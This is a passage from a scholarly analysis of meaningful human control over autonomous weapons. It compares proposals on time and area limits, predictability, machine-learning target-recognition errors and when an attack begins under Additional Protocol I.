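Commanders cannot always use all three kinds of measure to the same extent. Boulanin and colleagues therefore allow a stronger measure of one kind to compensate for a weaker one of another. When many missiles attack a ship, its crew has no time to consider each one, so it has to rely more on strict limits on the weapon and on control of the surroundings. A commander who expects an enemy to jam the radio link through which an officer supervises a munition needs a narrower range of targets and a dependable fail-safe.

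Boulanin and colleagues want strict limits on how long a weapon operates. They want weapons that operate for long periods to have narrower target profiles, tighter limits on area, fail-safes and more control of the environment. If targets may be among civilians and the situation can change quickly, the user can't rely on planning assumptions alone, and also needs limits of time and space and real-time supervision for as long as the weapon operates.

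The type of target affects how much compensation is needed. A warship stays a military objective, but a bridge is one only in some circumstances. A user without real-time control over what was happening around the bridge could not assume that it remained a military objective throughout a long operation.

Participants at the Stockholm workshop tried out combinations of measures on fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination suited every case, because the right one depended on the weapon, the people using it, and whether they could predict, observe and control the surroundings while an enemy tried to interfere. Boulanin and colleagues therefore offer a method for choosing measures, but no formula for how far tightening one allows another to be loosened. A commander can learn from them that closing a road may justify a longer flight, but not how much longer.

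Boulanin and colleagues see limits to how far one kind of measure can replace another. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone can secure compliance with IHL in most of today's fighting. Controlling the environment does not relieve users of their duty to judge the attack, and supervision is "not a panacea". In most foreseeable circumstances they want all three kinds of measure, though their wording varies. At one point they say that every foreseeable scenario needs all three, but elsewhere they accept that a weapon used only against objects might sometimes do without live supervision, though only if the other measures made the user certain enough that no legally protected person was at risk.

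Supervision is also expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

*N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry. The additional person is a safety officer. If a munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, one munition needs three people and four need nine. A six-hour search would occupy all nine people throughout, unless their work could vary with the phase of the flight. Boulanin and colleagues suggest it could, because a weapon on its way to the target area may need less supervision than one that has arrived, armed itself and started to search.

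Boulanin and colleagues hold that users, meaning those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack, must make the judgement. Careful work by designers cannot replace users' decisions about a specific attack. If there is a clear risk that events will invalidate the planning assumptions, users must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and deactivate it. The proposal therefore combines a test that a commander can apply at launch with a duty to act if the situation changes. It leaves states to decide whether to put these measures into binding rules, standards or guidance on good practice.

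The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether such measures would always be necessary. Some thought better technology could eventually overcome the difficulties, so that users would need to exercise less control during an attack. Others thought IHL requires people to make these judgements however capable the machine becomes, a position Boulanin and colleagues illustrate with Maya Brehm's legal study. Both groups accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum for now. If a munition could reliably recognise a school bus, the first group might accept that its user could safely give it a longer flight, while the second would hold that the user must still make the judgements IHL requires.

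### Context control as a step towards prediction

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed proposals in official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and combined their common features into one framework. It has five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering is a military term for choosing a weapon and a way of using it that will have the desired effect on a target.

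Kwik orders the elements causally and chronologically, following the military targeting process. Awareness informs weaponeering and context control. Awareness and context control then "permit prediction", and further links lead to accountability.

In this order, a limit of time or area is a form of context control, because it determines which surroundings the weapon will operate in. The commander who knows about the animals on the road at four o'clock has awareness. Choosing a munition with a small warhead is weaponeering, and confining it to the valley and setting it to shut down at three is context control. She can then predict with some confidence what the munition will strike, and superiors or a court can fairly ask her to answer for the result.

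If nobody had learned about the animals, the commander would have had no particular reason to set the timer for three o'clock rather than five. Kwik lists several ways awareness can fail: the person in control may be poorly trained, trust the machine too much, or know too little about the environment to intervene correctly.

The same order helps an investigator find where a failure occurred. If the munition hits the animals and their owners, the investigator can ask whether the commander never learned about them or knew and set the timer too late. Kwik offers the framework partly to address the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon system does something unlawful.

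One of the peer reviewers of Kwik's article singled out as important the claim that predictability and accountability are goals of meaningful human control, not facets of it. The published article nevertheless lists both under the heading of facets. If predictability is part of control, a commander who can't predict the outcome lacks part of that control. If it is a goal, context control is a way of reaching it, and a time limit serves no purpose where the commander can predict the outcome just as well without one.

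### A new decision before each strike

Amoroso and Tamburrini complained that the concept of meaningful human control lacked content, and later proposed what it should require. They rely less on limits of time and area than on having a person choose or approve each target, and they derive that requirement from three roles that people must keep.

The human must be a "fail-safe actor", who catches mistakes that a machine makes and a person would not. For example, researchers have tricked image-recognition software into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. The human must also be an "accountability attractor", someone a court could hold responsible for a war crime, and a "moral agency enactor", so that decisions about people's lives come from someone capable of moral choice.

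Long duration does most harm to the second of these roles. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in those situations without the order. Here the outcome is that the munition destroys the four vehicles and harms nobody else. With a two-minute flight, the commander can be confident that the munition will meet a situation like the one on her screen, and in such situations her order succeeds. Over six hours she cannot be confident of this, because the road may fill with families. If they die, she could plausibly tell a court that she neither intended nor foresaw their deaths, and perhaps nobody else did either.

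Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula for keeping the three roles in human hands. Instead, they let the required control vary with the mission, on a scale of five levels that they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
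4. A program selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with nobody further involved.

"Bridge rules" connect each mission to a level of control. The "if" part of a rule describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part states the level. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, level 4 is enough. The "where" description covers the weapon's surroundings, especially civilians and how quickly things change. Time is covered mainly under "how", because a weapon that can loiter is harder to predict, which pushes the rule towards levels 1 and 2.

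The stricter levels, 1 and 2, apply to every weapon and every use unless states have agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow level 3 for targets that people selected during planning, so that an operator need only confirm that nothing affecting the attack's lawfulness has changed. They would also allow it for attacks on people, or on vehicles with people inside, in places such as deserts or the high seas where no civilians are present.

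Under the default, the munition in the valley would circle and report what it had found, and the commander would choose a target. Even if the munition had been in the air for six hours, she might have made her decision only seconds before it struck. She would not need to predict the whole afternoon, because she could look at the road again. Of the accounts considered so far, this is the closest to the strong form of the claim about control, because it requires a fresh judgement before a strike.

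The default also amounts to a ban on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, which states could relax only by agreement. At levels 1 to 3 a person intervenes before the weapon applies force, so on the usual definition it is not an autonomous weapon system. Requiring a fresh human decision achieves little if the person gives it little thought. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the human merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the result is an autonomous weapon "masquerading as remote-controlled".

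Limits of time and area matter most at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this level incompatible with meaningful human control, and they criticise the Dutch government for treating control at the planning stage as enough. They make an exception only when time and space are restricted so severely that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a human operator.

For Amoroso and Tamburrini, a short flight and a small area do not justify an exception unless the operator has, in effect, already picked the targets. When an operator fires a salvo of missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks, and the tanks are allocated among the missiles automatically, they attribute the choice of targets to the operator, who had already identified the tanks. They reach a different conclusion about the British Brimstone missile when it searches a designated area for targets. The operator must believe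 that the area contains valid targets, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted. But the missile still finds and chooses them, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it, though they admit that the case is borderline.

The strict default is harder to stretch than Article 36's "sufficiently". Without an agreed exception, a person would have to choose each target, so a government could not interpret the standard to allow a week-long search. But operators of missile defences such as Iron Dome, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider acceptable, would also have to choose each incoming rocket as a target until states agreed on an exception, and they would often have too little time. The proposal therefore depends on states negotiating the obvious exceptions together with the default.

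### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Time, area and surroundings | Who must judge | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | No separate limit; the operator needs sufficient information about the context | Those who choose the target or use the weapon, each for their own part | Nobody may be answerable for the strike; the legal consequence is left open |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Limits on all three, adjusted to the target, the supervision and each other | Those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack | Other measures must compensate; users must be able to intervene and deactivate the weapon |
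| Kwik | Context control, which together with awareness permits prediction | Mainly the military commander | Prediction suffers, and with it the basis for accountability |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Factors that set the level of human control; very tight limits may rarely permit level 5 | A person who chooses or approves the target, or in agreed cases supervises | The use is impermissible at that level; levels 1 and 2 apply by default |

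These accounts all treat limits on time and area as a means to foresight or supervision, and none gives a figure in hours or kilometres. Kwik values control of the context because it helps a commander to predict. Boulanin and colleagues come closest to an independent requirement, since they insist on limiting duration and area in nearly all circumstances, but they too justify the limits by what users can foresee and supervise. Article 36's treaty language makes the limits a separate duty, but the reasoning behind it is also about foresight.

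The accounts differ over whether good foresight at launch can replace a decision close to the strike. Suppose a navy closes a stretch of sea to all civilian traffic and releases a weapon there for a week. Only enemy warships fit the weapon's target profile, and the commander can foresee the results on the seventh day as well as on the first. Horowitz and Scharre's three components and Kwik's order of steps would seem to allow this. Boulanin and colleagues might accept it if the commander had exercised real judgement about the attack, though the length of the operation and the crews aboard the ships would make them cautious. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve each target, even on the high seas, because the ships have people on board, some of whom may have surrendered.

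By contrast, Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets without any human input or oversight at the time. In his view, operational constraints and targeting parameters that people set in advance can preserve both control and clear lines of responsibility. Those constraints could include limits of time and area, which would then serve the purpose that Amoroso and Tamburrini assign to a person checking again.

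The choice between these positions affects what better technology could justify. If limits of time and area are only a means to predictability, a force with better surveillance or a more selective munition can argue for a longer search over a wider area. If control requires a new decision before each strike, the force must still make that decision, though better surveillance may improve it.

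## Do a larger area and a longer duration always make the outcome less predictable?

Every account that justifies limits on time and area because they help commanders foresee the outcome assumes that a larger area and a longer duration make the outcome harder to predict. Article 36 holds that this follows logically for any given environment. Boulanin and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it is "generally" likely, depending on the weapon and the environment. Which claim is right depends on what the commander is trying to predict.

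### Why the claim holds within one environment

The valley commander's assessment will stay accurate if nothing relevant changes anywhere in the area of operation while the munition can still strike. A change is relevant if it matters to her decision and she had not already allowed for it.

If nothing relevant changes anywhere in the valley for six hours, then nothing relevant changes on the road in the first two minutes. The reverse does not follow, because the road may stay empty for two minutes and then fill with families. Every course of events that keeps her assessment accurate for the whole valley and the full six hours therefore also keeps it accurate for the road and the two minutes, so the longer and wider version cannot be the more probable one. In symbols, if area B contains area A, and time U is at least as long as time T, then

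P(no relevant change in B up to U) ≤ P(no relevant change in A up to T)

The argument does not depend on how people move or on whether one change makes another more likely. It applies equally well to a town, a desert or the open sea.

The argument proves slightly less than Article 36 claimed, because it shows only that the probability cannot rise as the area grows. If the commander extends the area to include a cliff face that nobody can reach, the probability stays the same. The argument also applies only when one area lies inside the other, so it cannot show whether the outcome would be more predictable in a valley or on a stretch of sea.

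A longer duration can even make the outcome more predictable if the weapon cannot strike for most of it. Suppose a commander decides at noon to attack a vehicle parked in a market street. The street is crowded now, but a curfew will empty it by three in the morning. A munition that waits until three and then searches for ten minutes has a duration of about fifteen hours, yet she can foresee its effects better than those of a munition that immediately searches for ten minutes. She would not gain this predictability from a munition that searches continuously from noon until three in the morning, because it could strike while the street is still crowded.

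### A model of people walking into the area

None of the published accounts attaches numbers to the argument. The following model is only an illustration, and its figures are invented.

Suppose the commander has checked a circle of radius *r* and found no civilians inside. Around it, *d* people per square kilometre are walking in straight lines at speed *v*, each in a random direction. In time *T* each of them covers a distance of *vT*. Of the people heading north, those who will enter the circle start from a region with the same area as a strip 2*r* wide and *vT* long. The same is true of every other direction, so the expected number of people who enter is

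*N* = 2*dvrT*

If people move independently of one another, the chance that nobody enters is

P(nobody enters) = exp(−2*dvrT*)

| | Density per square km | Speed | Radius | Duration | Expected entries | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 5 people | 4 km/h | 0.5 km | 15 minutes | 5 | 0.7% |
| Desert | 0.05 people | 4 km/h | 0.5 km | 15 minutes | 0.05 | 95% |
| Sea | 0.001 vessels | 20 km/h | 5 km | 1 hour | 0.2 | 82% |

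The town and the desert differ only in how many people are moving around. Five moving people per square kilometre is low for a town, closer to a small town late at night than to a market day, but the commander can still be almost certain that somebody will walk into the circle within 15 minutes.

The circle at sea has a hundred times the area of the circle in the town, and the weapon operates there for four times as long, but the chance that nobody enters is 82 per cent at sea and less than 1 per cent in the town. This supports Article 36's caveat that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a small area of land. To reach 82 per cent in the town, she would have to cut the duration from a quarter of an hour to 36 seconds, while in the desert she could allow a full hour.

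Within each environment, a longer duration still makes the outcome harder for her to predict. If the weapon at sea operates for six hours, the chance that no vessel enters falls to 30 per cent. After a day it is below 1 per cent, about the same as in the town after fifteen minutes.

The model can also partly show whether a commander who doubles the area can compensate by halving the time. This depends on how much of the area she has checked. Doubling the area of a circle increases its radius by only about 41 per cent, so if she also halves the time, fewer people will enter than before. But if she has not checked the additional ground, the number of people who may already be there grows in proportion to the area, and a shorter flight does not reduce it.

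People follow roads, keep to working hours and avoid places where there is shooting, rather than walking in straight lines at random as the model assumes. Someone who enters the area may also be far from the target when the munition strikes. The model is therefore useful for comparing situations, but not for setting a limit.

### Steadier totals and less certain strikes

A commander may instead be trying to predict a total, such as how many people will enter the area or how many civilians an operation will harm. The larger the total, the less it varies in proportion to its size.

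In the model, the typical deviation from an expected count of *N* is √*N*, so the relative spread is 1/√*N*. With 5 expected entries, it is about 45 per cent. If the weapon stays over the town for 25 hours instead of 15 minutes, the expected number rises to 500 and the relative spread falls to about 4.5 per cent. The commander could then forecast the number of entries with a typical error of about 22, but the chance that her circle stays empty is practically zero.

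The same can happen with harm. Suppose each person who enters has an independent 2 per cent chance of being hurt. Over the quarter of an hour, the expected number of people hurt is 0.1, so usually nobody is hurt. Over the 25 hours, it is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. The longer operation's toll is more predictable relative to its size, but she knows less about who will be hurt, when, and whether the strike that hurts them will be worth the harm.

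Research on self-driving cars offers an example of a total that stays fairly steady from day to day. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) took a performance estimate from the first day of a road evaluation and applied it unchanged to the second and third days. The errors were 4.21 and 6.49 per cent, and correcting for the different traffic situations on those days reduced them to below 1 per cent. Such an estimate can be accurate for a whole day without predicting where the next lorry will cut in.

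A military planner could use steady totals to argue for longer and wider operations. If experience shows that a hundred munitions released over a province will hit about ten civilian vehicles, the planner might call the outcome predictable and weigh ten vehicles against the value of the campaign. Article 36 warned in 2016 that a large operation judged only by its broadly expected outcomes might seem permissible while containing many individual actions that would each break the law.

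### When many things change together

Totals are this steady only when people move independently, and in war they often do not. Suppose the people around the town travel in families of ten. The expected number who enter in fifteen minutes is still 5, or half a family on average. But the chance that nobody enters rises from 0.7 per cent to 61 per cent, and if anyone enters, at least ten people do. Over 25 hours, the expected number is fifty families, and the relative spread of the total is about 14 per cent instead of 4.5 per cent.

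A shared cause can make the outcome much harder to predict. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the authorities order an evacuation that raises traffic tenfold for the whole period. The expected number of arrivals over 25 hours is then 500 without the order and 5,000 with it. Watching more roads or running the operation for longer would not average out this uncertainty, because the order affects every road for the whole period. A planner who forecasts from ordinary days will have a precise figure, but it will be far too low if the evacuation is ordered.

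A market day fills many roads at once, but its date is known, so a commander can find it out and allow for it. A ceasefire is harder to foresee and may change the legal status of every target in a province within a minute. Limiting the area hardly reduces this risk, since the ceasefire applies to one road as much as to the whole province. Limiting the duration does reduce it, because a ceasefire is more likely to begin during a longer operation. Where the main danger is a single event of this kind, a tight limit on area is a poor substitute for a limit on time.

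### Uncertainty that comes from the machine

So far the munition has always behaved as the commander expected, and only the surroundings have varied. If the munition itself behaves unexpectedly, a small area and a short flight may not do much to help her predict the outcome.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) uses "predictability" in a broad sense, for foresight of the outcome, and in a narrow sense, for knowledge of the process by which the weapon carries out its task. It distinguishes both from reliability, which is how consistently the weapon works without failing.

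The ICRC gives the example of a loitering munition that attacks radars. It has both of these properties but is still highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because its user does not know which radar it will attack or who will be nearby. Limits on time and area reduce this kind of uncertainty.

Tighter limits on time and area help much less with a munition that fails at random or works by a process nobody understands. If it mistakes one lorry in ten for a tank, and there is one lorry on the road, the commander faces a one-in-ten risk of a wrong strike however small she makes the area around that lorry. Tighter limits reduce the number of lorries the munition encounters, but not the chance of error with each one.

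For weapons that use machine learning, this chance of error also depends on where the weapon is used. Recent experiments on target recognition show that the effect can be large.

### Target recognition in unfamiliar surroundings

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested software that identifies vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. The main dataset contains 40 types of civilian vehicle, recorded in several kinds of terrain and from four downward viewing angles. Shaya trained a modern neural network on the images and measured how often it named the right type, which random guessing would do 2.5 per cent of the time.

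To find out what the network had learned, Shaya trained and tested it again with a black square over every vehicle. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, this network still identified the right vehicle 63.3 per cent of the time from the surrounding ground alone. With the complete image, accuracy was 90.8 per cent, but a buyer could not tell from that figure that the network might be relying partly on the ground.

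Shaya then trained the network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Removing the background made the network more accurate in new scenes, so the background had been causing some of its errors. This solved only a small part of the problem, since the network was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images relied more heavily on the background and scored 16.8 per cent on complete images in the new scenes.

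Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. With the same amount of training data, Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. At the training angles, it averaged between 83 and 89 per cent. A munition that dives as it searches may pass through several such angles during a short flight over a small area.

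In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had training images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised those few only 9.0 per cent of the time and mostly labelled them as types it had seen from that angle. Its accuracy was higher, at 22.4 per cent, when it had no images from that angle for any type. An armed force is likely to have many images of enemy armour and few of the lorries in a particular district, so its software could similarly label those lorries as armour, though Shaya did not test this.

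These results show that software can get an excellent test score while depending on the surroundings, and fail as soon as those surroundings change. They do not measure how often a weapon would strike the wrong thing. Shaya used a public dataset, not any weapon's software. Telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is also harder than telling a tank from a bus, and a commander would not mind if the software confused two models of tank.

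Classifier accuracy on real footage of military vehicles shows similar variation on a smaller scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested one image classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles from three publicly available videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. Alblas and colleagues attribute the difference to video quality. They used a general-purpose classifier that they had not trained for the task, so a specialised one might do better. Their explanation of why testing is difficult applies more widely: nobody can test such software on every image it might have to classify, so engineers judge it on a finite sample.

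### Changes that do little damage, or damage of another kind

Unfamiliar conditions can ruin a detector's performance, but they do not always. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports how detectors trained on one set of thermal images performed on others, using a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding drones and penalises false detections. Detectors trained on greyscale datasets scored below 0.095 on a dataset called LRDDv3. But a detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 and 0.764 on two other datasets, while detectors trained on those datasets' own images scored 0.685 and 0.625 respectively. It is therefore difficult to tell how well a detector will work in a new setting without testing it there.

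Bad weather also affects some detectors less than one might expect. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors on artificial scenes in clear weather and on the same scenes in bad weather. Snow lowered the detectors' scores by between 8.2 and 12.2 percentage points, depending on how precisely the detector had to locate the drone. Rain had a moderate effect and falling leaves almost none. Most of the additional errors were missed drones, not false alarms.

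Failing to detect a target is usually less dangerous for civilians than mistaking something else for one. But if a munition keeps searching, the first error makes the second more likely. If snow hides the four armoured vehicles from its sensors, the munition stays in the air and scans more of the other traffic in the valley, and it could mistake any of those vehicles for a target.

The commander can't safely rely on the software to report when its accuracy has dropped. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines methods that estimate a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs, without checking them against known answers. One common type of method tends to overestimate accuracy once conditions have shifted. The researchers propose comparing the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data instead, and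 expect this to be more dependable.

Some changes cannot be detected by any sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes a covariate shift, in which the inputs change, from a concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes. Snow on the road is a covariate shift, and engineers can prepare for it by training the software on snowy images. It would be a concept shift if the commander's own side captured the four vehicles. They would have the same shape and heat as before, so a munition that recognised them correctly would strike them, and better recognition would make that mistake more certain.

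### What the commander has to be able to foresee

The experiments with radar images support a requirement that Article 36 set out years earlier. In a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Predictability & understanding technology*, Moyes said that users need not understand every line of code, but should be able to explain which external conditions will trigger the weapon. He imagined software that has learned to recognise tanks in a way nobody can describe, so that its user could say only that it attacks things that look like tanks. If the software has instead learned to recognise the ground on which tanks stood during training, even that explanation is false, and using the weapon in a smaller area would not make it true.

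Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control of a weapon that learns may be unnecessary for compliance with IHL, or may even hinder it, because such a weapon could one day process more information than a person can. Hua instead adopts the legal scholar Alan Schuller's standard, under which nobody needs to control the weapon further once it is in use if its compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. Hua adds that designers should go beyond this standard and make compliance as predictable as they can.

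On this view, a commander does not need to know what the weapon will strike, as long as she can expect the strike to be lawful. This is a sensible correction to the ICRC's broad sense of predictability, if that sense is taken literally. If a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, not knowing which ship the weapon will hit makes little difference to whether the attack is lawful.

But Hua's test does not remove the need for limits. Even a small chance that any one strike is unlawful adds up over many strikes, as it did with the lorries that might fit a target profile. The radar experiments also suggest that testing a weapon in one kind of terrain cannot establish how small that chance is in another. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) adds that what counts as reasonable performance in a military operation is an open question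 and depends heavily on context.

The accounts of human control therefore need a sense of predictability between knowing the exact target and knowing the total harm. The commander must be able to foresee that she would be prepared to approve any strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any moment when it can fire. This requires a consistent machine, but consistency is not enough, because a perfectly consistent munition will also strike a captured tank. An accurate forecast of total harm is not enough either, because the total may include strikes she would have refused.

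The link between time, area and predictability holds most firmly when predictability means an operator's confidence that every possible strike would be acceptable. A larger area or a longer period in which the weapon can fire adds possible strikes and removes none, so it should never increase that confidence unless the operator also learns more about the area or gains a way to intervene.

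## Does the law of war require a judgement that is still accurate when force is applied?

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main IHL rules on attacks, requires people to make certain judgements about each attack but does not limit how long a weapon may search for targets or how large an area it may cover. The facts behind those judgements can change between launch and strike. Whether a judgement must still be accurate at the time of the strike depends on when an attack begins, how much one attack can include, and what the people responsible must do after launch.

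### What the Protocol requires, and when

| Provision | What it requires of people | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 49(1) | Nothing by itself; it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence | It gives no beginning or end |
| Article 51(4) | To direct each attack at a specific military objective, with a weapon they can aim at it and whose effects they can limit | When they attack |
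| Article 51(5)(a) | Not to bombard clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as if they were one | When they define the target |
| Article 51(5)(b) | Not to attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the advantage they anticipate | Before the attack, looking ahead |
| Article 52(2) | To treat an object as a target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage | In the circumstances "ruling at the time" |
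| Article 57(1) | To take constant care to spare civilians | Throughout military operations |
| Article 57(2)(a) | To do everything feasible to verify targets, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | When they plan or decide on the attack |
| Article 57(2)(b) | To cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive | Until the attack is over |

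To apply the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a commander forecasts an attack's civilian harm and military advantage. Article 52(2) instead concerns the target itself. Whatever anyone believes about a bridge, it is a military objective only while it contributes effectively to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage. When users assess a weapon's possible strikes in advance, the ICRC wants them to ensure, as far as they can reasonably foresee, that both conditions will hold when each strike happens.

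A weapon can therefore hit a protected object without anyone breaking a rule, because a commander can do everything Article 57 requires to verify the target and still be wrong. The article requires her to do everything feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

The duty to cancel in Article 57(2)(b) applies only if a problem "becomes apparent". Read alone, the provision would let a force avoid that duty by not looking for problems.

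The ICRC closes much of this gap with the duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. In its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If her unit has one munition that an officer can call off and another that nobody can, she may have to use the first. The ICRC also holds that commanders must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It does not consider instructions issued beforehand enough on their own. A timer set for three o'clock helps, but does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

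### When an attack begins and ends

Most of these duties apply to "attacks", so it matters when an attack starts. The drafters of Article 49 discussed this question for mines. Brehm (2017) cites the ICRC's 1987 commentary in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy. According to the commentary, there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. The drafters did not clarify whether that happens when soldiers lay the mine or when somebody walks towards it.

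Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) consider the same problem for autonomous weapons in a SIPRI study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A weapon might directly endanger people once it starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile, once it identifies one of them as a possible target, or only once it selects that person for a strike. Alternatively, lawyers could look for the human act that sets the violence in motion. The 1996 CCW protocol on mines does this by treating placing a mine as using it. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent is activation, though perhaps not if the weapon travels a long way before it starts searching.

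Suppose the munition in the valley takes off at noon, starts searching at half past twelve, and selects a vehicle a few seconds before striking it at six.

| If the attack begins when | It begins at | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A person activates the weapon | Noon | The commander must judge the attack six hours before the strike |
| The weapon starts to search | 12.30 | She has half an hour more to gather information, provided she can still stop it |
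| The weapon selects a target | Seconds before six | A person would have to judge the attack within those seconds |

Brehm sees difficulties with two ways of defining when an attack starts. If each selection of a target starts a new attack, people must apply the rules each time, which leaves little or no room for autonomous weapons. If the attack starts when the weapon is activated, there is room for them, but the commander launches the attack without knowing how many strikes it will involve or in what circumstances they will happen. The United States has suggested that activating a weapon might not be an attack.

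In a position paper of October 2025, reissued in 2026 with an executive summary and editorial updates, the ICRC argues that a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a person or object, but that all of these attacks begin when the weapon is activated. If a commander activates a weapon at noon that can strike four vehicles one after another, she starts four attacks and must judge all four then. The ICRC reasons that IHL requires humans to make these judgements, and by definition nobody intervenes after activation.

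Under this answer, one general judgement cannot cover four strikes, but each judgement is still six hours old if the weapon strikes at six. If the attack begins at noon, "at the time" in Article 52(2) might also mean noon, in which case a bridge that troops were using then would still count as a target at six, even if they had since left. The ICRC avoids this by requiring the target to be lawful at the time of the strike. Treating the attack as under way from noon also has a protective effect, because the duty to cancel it then applies all afternoon.

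The end of an attack is just as uncertain. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that an attack could end when somebody deactivates the weapon, when the weapon runs out of ammunition, or when it stops searching. If the commander gives the munition a new target profile in flight, she may have begun a new attack or resumed the old one. A new attack presumably requires new legal assessments, while a resumed one may not.

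States have also not clearly said how far a weapon may travel during one attack, or how wide the target area may be. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find broad agreement only that these limits depend on the surroundings, whether they contain protected people or objects, and how the weapon performs when conditions such as the weather change.

### How an attack can expand

Article 36 bases its legal argument on the size of an attack as well as its starting point. Moyes set it out in 2016, and it runs roughly as follows:

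1. IHL requires people to make legal judgements about each attack, concerning a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time.
2. A machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next, or set its own military objective, without a person making a new judgement.
3. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it must have some "spatial, temporal, or conceptual boundaries" if the law is to work.
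4. Autonomous weapons encourage armed forces to draw those boundaries more widely, so that a whole operation counts as one attack.
5. A single legal judgement then covers many strikes that nobody assessed.

The commander in the valley might start by attacking four vehicles on one road during one afternoon. Her successor might describe the next attack as one on enemy armour in the district that day, and headquarters might later launch fifty munitions in an attack on an enemy brigade's armour over a week. In each case an officer can truthfully say that she assessed the attack, but in the last case her one assessment has to cover fifty strikes.

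Moyes argued that programming legal judgements into a machine would mean abandoning a responsibility that the law gives to people, however well the machine performed. He also warned of a problem for weapon reviews, which examine whether people can use a weapon within the rules on attacks. A weapon passes more easily if its own use has widened the meaning of "attack".

Existing law restrains this expansion in places. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits a force from treating an ammunition store and a command post at opposite ends of a town as one target. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider it unsettled how the rule applies to target profiles. It might prevent a force from programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission without further authorisation, or it might permit this when the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective. The rule applies only to towns, villages and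 similar concentrations of civilians, so it would not restrict a search across thinly populated country.

The proportionality rule can also widen what counts as one attack. Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole", as does the United States. The ICRC accepts that related strikes can count together, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Its example is a force that uses loitering munitions against radars as part of an air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The value of destroying one radar then includes its contribution to defeating the system. A week of unconnected strikes on any armoured vehicles that appear would not qualify, so each strike would have to be justified by its own advantage.

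Article 36 argues convincingly that an attack needs a boundary. This is hard to deny, since proportionality has no meaning unless the harm and the advantage belong to something limited. But Article 36 does not establish where the boundary lies, and Moyes conceded that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow one. The argument is also strongest against weapons that strike many times. If one munition strikes one vehicle after six hours, the commander did assess an attack on one vehicle, and the problem is how old her assessment is.

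### Control that continues after launch

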